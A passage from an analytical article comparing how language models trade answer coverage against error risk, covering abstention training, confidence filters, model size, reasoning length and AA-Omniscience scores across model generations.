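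This prevented the collapse in Zeng and colleagues' tests. On mathematics, Llama abstained on 39% of questions and its precision rose from 19% to 28%. Without the changing bonus, abstention reached 80%. But stable coverage isn't enough. In the table above, UCPO had a higher average risk than an ordinary filter at the same coverage.

Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence in a separate output, much as in Damani and colleagues' method, and the system applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model. They also give right answers more weight, because under the p² reward, raising the chance of a right answer from 1% to 2% adds almost nothing to the reward, so training does little to improve the model on its hardest questions. In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 47%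 to about 80%, and accuracy and calibration improved.

### A second comparison

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also from October 2026, compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. The filter was an adapted copy of the model, trained on 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 questions to predict whether the unchanged model's answers were right. The abstention training used four versions of reinforcement learning, each on 504 questions.

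On TriviaQA, a filter based on the original model's self-verification score had 20.2% coverage and a risk of 23.0%. The trained filter had 30.9% coverage and a risk of 14.5%, averaged over required confidence levels of 65% and 85%. Recalibrating the original score with the same 8,000 answers brought no improvement, so the trained filter had learned something new about which answers were right.

One of the versions trained to abstain had almost the same coverage, 31.0%, but its risk was 25.7%. The paper reports the effect of raising the required confidence in the prompt from 65% to 85% for two versions, one trained with a penalty that varied with the required confidence and one with a fixed penalty. Coverage changed by only about 2 percentage points in both.

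These results support Zhang and colleagues' claims that a good filter can compete with abstention training and that a trained model's coverage is hard to adjust. They don't test the explanation, since the experimenters didn't train a model for accuracy before filtering its answers, or separate a model's ability to answer questions from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The reinforcement learning used fewer questions, and its results varied so much between runs that none of the planned comparisons between versions was conclusive. A better training recipe might have produced much better results.

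The trained filter, which was fitted only on TriviaQA, also had limits. On Natural Questions, its risk was 43.0% at 9.5% coverage. At the required confidence levels, it scored lower than a system that never answers. Every version of the reinforcement learning had the same result.

### When is training the better choice?

A model trained to abstain doesn't need a separate component to filter its answers. This helps developers who build products on another company's model, since they may be unable to afford repeated sampling or to get the activations that a probe needs. They get abstention at no extra cost, but they can't choose the coverage.

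Training is also attractive when nobody can fit a filter for the intended questions, for instance for lack of graded answers. In Damani and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar question sets, trained confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for a probe. The benefits of reinforcement learning can carry over to new subjects too. Training with TruthRL on CRAG reduced wrong answers to school mathematics problems from 16.3% to 12.7% and slightly increased right answers. This contrasts with the near-total abstention that fixed labels caused, so the choice of training method matters as much as the decision to train.

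Longer answers offer another reason to train a model to abstain. Asaria and colleagues point out that such a model can abstain from part of an answer as it writes. It might give the year of a treaty and admit that it doesn't know who signed it. This advantage is plausible but largely untested, because the experiments comparing trained abstainers with filters used short answers. A filter that checks each claim separately could do much the same.

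Developers can combine the two by training a model to abstain and then filtering its answers. Zhang and colleagues did this by using a probe to filter the answers of a Qwen3-8B model trained with TruthRL. On Natural Questions and PopQA, the combination sometimes had a lower risk at low coverage than a filtered model trained for accuracy, but it did worse at higher coverage. The probe could only reduce coverage further, because the TruthRL model had produced no answers to the questions it declined.

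## Do larger and newer models get a better tradeoff?

A developer can switch to a larger or newer model instead of training or filtering the current one. The newest models get a much better tradeoff on hard factual questions than earlier ones. On one test of such questions, the leading model in November 2025 answered about 67% and got 46% of its answers wrong. In autumn 2026, a model that answered about 63% got 7% of its answers wrong. Larger size and longer reasoning help less consistently, and they may not help at all on unanswerable questions.

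A new model's risk can fall for different reasons. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions right if it answered them all, and it withholds 40 answers, 30 of which would have been wrong. Its successor could have a lower risk in any of these ways:

| | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40 | 20 | 60% | 33% |
| Knows ten more answers | 50 | 10 | 60% | 17% |
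| Ranks its answers better | 46 | 14 | 60% | 23% |
| Has a stricter threshold | 33 | 7 | 40% | 18% |

A model's risk–coverage curve falls when the model knows more answers or gets better at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right. Zhang and colleagues make a similar distinction between answering ability and distinguishing ability. A stricter threshold moves the model along the same curve. It lowers risk almost as much as ten more known answers would, but the model gives 17 fewer right answers.

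### Are larger models better judges of their own answers?

Early evidence suggested that larger models get a better tradeoff. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found that, with the right prompt, larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of their chance of being right (noted in *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). But the tradeoff depends on how well those estimates rank right answers above wrong ones, and better calibration doesn't necessarily improve that ranking.

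Asaria and colleagues measured ranking directly in two model families, using word probability as the confidence score. In the Llama family, the AUROC rose with size, from 0.78 at 1 billion parameters to 0.82 at 3 billion and 0.86 at 8 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.76 to 0.78 and then fell to 0.73 for the largest model tested, which also had 8 billion parameters. All these models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about a model a hundred times larger.

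### Size and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* covers a much wider range of sizes, but it tests whether models decline questions that have no definite answer. It combines 20 existing or adapted datasets containing about 35,000 questions. Some questions lack a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram. Others rest on a false assumption, ask for an opinion, or concern something nobody knows. Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on them and mainly reported *recall*, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

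The versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall. The two best models on average were GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model much smaller than the largest Llama.

This makes sense, because a larger model knows more facts but still doesn't know the dog's weight. More accurate models were worse at abstaining on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained, but better at abstaining on school math problems with missing information.

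Recall on unanswerable questions is therefore a poor predictor of the risk–coverage curve on ordinary questions. A model could get much better at recognizing its own factual errors without getting better at noticing a missing detail, or the reverse.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (June 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues offered two explanations for the weak effect of size. One is that many of the test's labels are wrong. They ran four of their own models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and flagged every question on which all four disagreed with the official label about whether to abstain.

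They flagged 33% of the moral dilemmas and 33% of the medical questions, but only 1% of the school mathematics problems. The instructions for the moral dilemmas require a reply of A or B and forbid openings such as "I cannot", yet the label counts only an abstention as correct. The test's designers tried to make the medical questions unanswerable by deleting all but the first sentence of each patient's history. At least one is still answerable, because it asks which operation removes the entire breast and offers mastectomy as an option.

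These examples are convincing, but the percentages are less reliable. All four models had the same special training, so they may share mistakes, and their agreement doesn't prove a label is wrong. Li and colleagues also recalculated the scores without the moral and medical sets, but only for models with 14 billion parameters. Scores rose by 3 to 9 points, and the gaps between training methods widened slightly. It remains unknown whether larger models would outperform smaller ones on a cleaned test.

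Li and colleagues' other explanation is that training matters more than size. Their F1 score combines recall with the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Under each of three standard training methods, increasing model size from 4 to 14 billion parameters changed the score by less than 3 points. Their own method, which trains a model to judge which of two chains of reasoning is more trustworthy, added about 4 to 7 points at each size.

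*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), tested models on questions about video of a building's interior. Half the questions, such as what was inside a closed box, could not be answered from the video. Larger models did better within a family, but size was a poor predictor of performance across families. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a recall of 27%, compared with 22% for GPT-5 and 91% for people.

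Wu and colleagues' detailed results for the Qwen3-VL family also let us calculate how often each model abstained needlessly. The "thinking" versions write out their reasoning before answering.

| Parameters | Standard: unanswerable questions declined | Standard: answerable questions declined | Thinking: unanswerable questions declined | Thinking: answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
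| 2 billion | 23.6% | 11.9% | 25.6% | 8.6% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 6.7% | 27.1% | 6.1% |
| 8 billion | 33.9% | 7.5% | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| 32 billion | 31.3% | 4.5% | 21.7% | 2.0% |

Size helped the standard models at first, but the benefit levelled off after 8 billion parameters. The gap between the share of unanswerable questions a model declined and the share of answerable ones it declined grew from 12 percentage points at 2 billion parameters to 26 at 8 billion, then stayed at about 27. The 32-billion-parameter model had lower recall than the 8-billion one, meaning that it declined fewer unanswerable questions. But it also declined fewer answerable ones, so it distinguished the two about as well and abstained less often.

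### How to read AA-Omniscience scores

The best source of comparable figures on models' own factual errors is AA-Omniscience, a test run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An AI system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer that an expert might know.

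The models can't look anything up. Their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the question is about the heating value of a fuel and the correct answer is 24.8 in the requested units, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

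Artificial Analysis publishes three figures for each model. *Accuracy* (a) is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The *net score* (n) is accuracy minus the share of all questions the model answers incorrectly. The *hallucination rate* (h) is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

The hallucination rate differs from risk. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right has a risk of 10% but a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains on the questions it can't answer correctly. A model can also get a low hallucination rate by abstaining often. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters.

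Coverage and risk follow from the published figures if partially correct answers count as abstentions:

- The wrong-answer share is a − n, which also equals h(1 − a).
- Coverage is a + (a − n), or 2a − n.
- Risk is (a − n)/(2a − n).

Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score in November 2025, at 4.8 points out of 100, with an accuracy of 36%. Its wrong-answer share was therefore 31.2%, its coverage 67.2% and its risk 46%. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score a model would get by never answering.

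Counting partial answers as silence changes coverage and risk only slightly. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in September (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while the formula gives it 91.0% coverage. If partial answers counted as errors instead, the model's risk would be 28% rather than 26%.

### Larger open models know more

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed accuracy and hallucination rates for more than 200 models, including several open families in different sizes. The coverage and risk figures below are calculated from that list. The Qwen3 results are for the models without extended reasoning.

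| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 4% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 7% | 97% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | 13% | 93% | 86% |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 18% | 89% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 billion | 1% | 33% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 billion | 4% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 8% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 12% | 91% | 86% |
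| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 8% | 46% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 19% | 80% | 76% |

Within each family, accuracy rises and risk falls as the models get larger. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports a strong relationship between accuracy and size across open models. The Qwen3 models all answered about 90% of the questions or more, so most of their improvement must have come from answering more questions correctly rather than from abstaining better.

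Coverage does not follow the same pattern. Llama 3.1 70B answered far more questions than the 8-billion-parameter version, and its hallucination rate was 75%, compared with 42% for the smaller model. Yet the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a rate of only 51%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that this model had a better net score than some larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, because it guessed less often. Size seems to determine much of a model's factual knowledge, while its developers' training choices determine how often it guesses when it lacks that knowledge.

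Even the largest models in the table were wrong at least three times out of four. At t = 0.5 or above, all of them would score worse on these questions than a model that never answered. The questions are much harder than those most people ask.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them to do this by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions were on average 24% worse at abstaining, although they were more accurate on answerable problems. They were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where they often made up information that the question left out. Their written reasoning sometimes included doubts about a question, but the final answer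 was still definite.

Li and colleagues' results are more mixed. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics, which raised its average accuracy on mathematics tests from 47% to 67%. When the prompt for *AbstentionBench* included an instruction to abstain on unanswerable questions, the training lowered the model's recall from 60% to 50%. With an ordinary prompt, the training raised recall from 39% to 45%. Li and colleagues started from a model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, while the models Kirichenko and colleagues compared had, which may explain part of the difference.

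A model can also reason for longer without further training. Kirichenko and colleagues limited the reasoning of one model, s1.1, to different lengths between 512 and 4,096 tokens. Longer reasoning made it more accurate, but its abstention on unanswerable questions stayed the same or got worse. Results were mixed for OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning they could adjust only through a setting.

Longer reasoning looks more useful in *Is That Your Final Answer?* (2025). Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme tested an earlier version of the same model, s1, and another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, on 30 hard competition problems that all had answers. They set the length of the reasoning between 500 and 8,000 tokens, adding the word "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped early. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its final answer.

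As the reasoning got longer, the models solved more problems, and DeepSeek-R1's average confidence in its right answers also rose. At a strict confidence threshold of 0.95, the models gave only a few answers after short reasoning, but these were very accurate. After longer reasoning they gave more answers, sometimes with lower accuracy. They were now answering harder problems that they had previously skipped, so the lower accuracy doesn't mean that the extra reasoning did harm.

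The models improved at about the same rate when they had to answer every question. But at a threshold of 0.95, with an error losing as many points as a right answer gained, DeepSeek-R1 did much better at the longer lengths. The test had only 30 problems, though, so one problem changes accuracy at full coverage by more than 3 percentage points.

The two studies are compatible. Jurayj and colleagues used an outside program to withhold answers the model might have got wrong, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the model itself would decline questions with no answer. Longer reasoning can help a model work out a solution and become more confident in it, but it can also give the model more chances to invent a missing fact.

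AA-Omniscience also tests models on factual questions, where reasoning might seem less useful. The table gives results from March 2026 for OpenAI models at different reasoning-effort settings.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 28% | 62% | 90% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 37% | 47% | 85% | 56% |
| GPT-5 | High | 41% | 49% | 89% | 55% |
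| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 18% | 72% | 90% | 80% |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 22% | 33% | 55% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 24% | 41% | 65% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 29% | 43% | 72% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 38% | 38% | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | Extra high | 44% | 45% | 89% | 51% |

For all three models, the first increase in effort produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Extended reasoning had a similar effect on Claude Opus 4.5, raising its right answers from 41% to 46% and lowering its wrong answers from 45% to 32%. Reasoning may help a model recall a fact or detect that its first guess doesn't fit.

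Further reasoning effort mostly led the OpenAI models to answer more questions. When GPT-5 mini went from medium to high effort, only about 18% of its additional answers were right, so the extra reasoning was worthwhile only if errors did very little harm. At GPT-5.2's highest setting, coverage rose by 13 percentage points and risk hardly changed, with 46% of the additional answers right.

### Newer generations

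A new generation of models usually combines several changes, such as different training data, longer reasoning and sometimes more parameters. Companies seldom reveal enough to separate their effects, but AA-Omniscience results still show the combined effect. The table lists each model at its highest reasoning setting with published results. The last two rows come from version 1.1 of the test, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026.

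| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 53% | 92% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 96% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 78% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 41% | 49% | 89% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 38% | 32% | 70% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44% | 45% | 89% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 67% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 32% | 78% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 85% | 28% |
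| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 87% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 91% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (version 1.1) | 68% | 22% | 90% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) | 59% | 5% | 63% | 7% |

Each row is a single operating point, so when one model has lower risk and lower coverage than another, a stricter threshold may be the only reason.

Some comparisons are conclusive, however. A model with higher coverage and lower risk than another is also better at the lower coverage, because withholding its answers at random would reduce its coverage without raising its risk on average. Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 beats Opus 4.1, Opus 5 beats Opus 4.5, and Fable 5 beats Opus 5. These models have lower curves, at least up to the coverage of the older model, and most of the improvement came from more right answers. (Anthropic's Fable models pass some messages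 that their safety checks flag to another Claude model, so their scores partly reflect that model too.)

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are easy to compare because their coverage is almost the same. At 89% coverage, GPT-5.2's risk was 4 percentage points lower than GPT-5's. GPT-5.1, released between them, abstained far more than either.

OpenAI's models have moved back and forth between caution and guessing. The hallucination rate was 82% for GPT-5, 51% for GPT-5.1 and 80% for GPT-5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that it then fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Wrong answers must therefore have fallen by more than 44%, whatever the exact accuracy. Sol withheld very few answers, and withholding more could not have added correct ones, so Astra almost certainly has a better tradeoff curve as well as being more cautious.

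Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 17.8 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Gemini 3 Pro and only 0.7 fewer right ones. To get the same result by filtering Gemini 3 Pro's answers, a developer would have needed a filter accurate enough that about 96% of the answers it withheld were wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which used different models and easier questions, 85% of the answers withheld by the semantic-entropy filter were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore probably has a lower curve. But we can't tell from its accuracy score whether it only ranks its answers better or could also answer more questions correctly, because some of the answers it withheld might have been right.

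The change from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 looks more like a move along the curve. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score did not change. A slightly more lenient answering threshold on Fable 5 could have had much the same effect.

### The newest models and the changed test

Version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that models had come to answer too easily. This lowers most models' scores even though the models haven't changed, but Fable 5.1's net score rose from about 43 to 46. For example, if a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, its risk is 25%. If ten of the questions it got right are removed, its risk rises to 29%. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't strictly comparable.

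Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 59%, calculated as (n + h)/(1 + h), where n is the net score divided by 100 and h is the hallucination rate as a fraction. Claude Opus 5.5 came second with a net score of 48. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it ranked third or lower on net score, so it answered at most about half of the questions.

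The difference between the versions is far too small to explain the progress since Claude Opus 4.1. At roughly two-thirds coverage, the lowest risk in these results fell from 46% to 7% in about a year. Newer training data probably explains little of this drop, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information first published in 2025. Memorized questions are also an unlikely explanation. Artificial Analysis has published only a tenth of the original questions, and across 86 models, the average scores on public and private questions in version 1.1 differed by 0.2 points.

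Developers may still have trained their models to do well under instructions like those in the test, which tell a model to abstain unless it is confident. A chatbot without that instruction may answer more questions and make more errors. Results could also differ on unanswerable questions.

Newer models include Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Fable 5.2 first on the firm's index of general ability, with a score of 65. Jackson and colleagues found that overall ability did not reliably predict either knowledge or a low hallucination rate, so that rank is not evidence of a better tradeoff.

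Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. As the companies have set them up, Fable 5.1 is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.54 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which means a threshold t below 35%. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 45 points per 100 questions and Fable 5.1 about 2. If it loses 9, Gemini 4 Carbon scores about 18 and Fable 5.1 about −130.

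A developer might be able to make Fable 5.1 as reliable as Gemini 4 Carbon by filtering its answers. At 63% coverage, the filter would have to withhold 79% of Fable 5.1's wrong answers but only 14% of its right ones. Only a test of both models at the same coverage could show which has the lower error rate.
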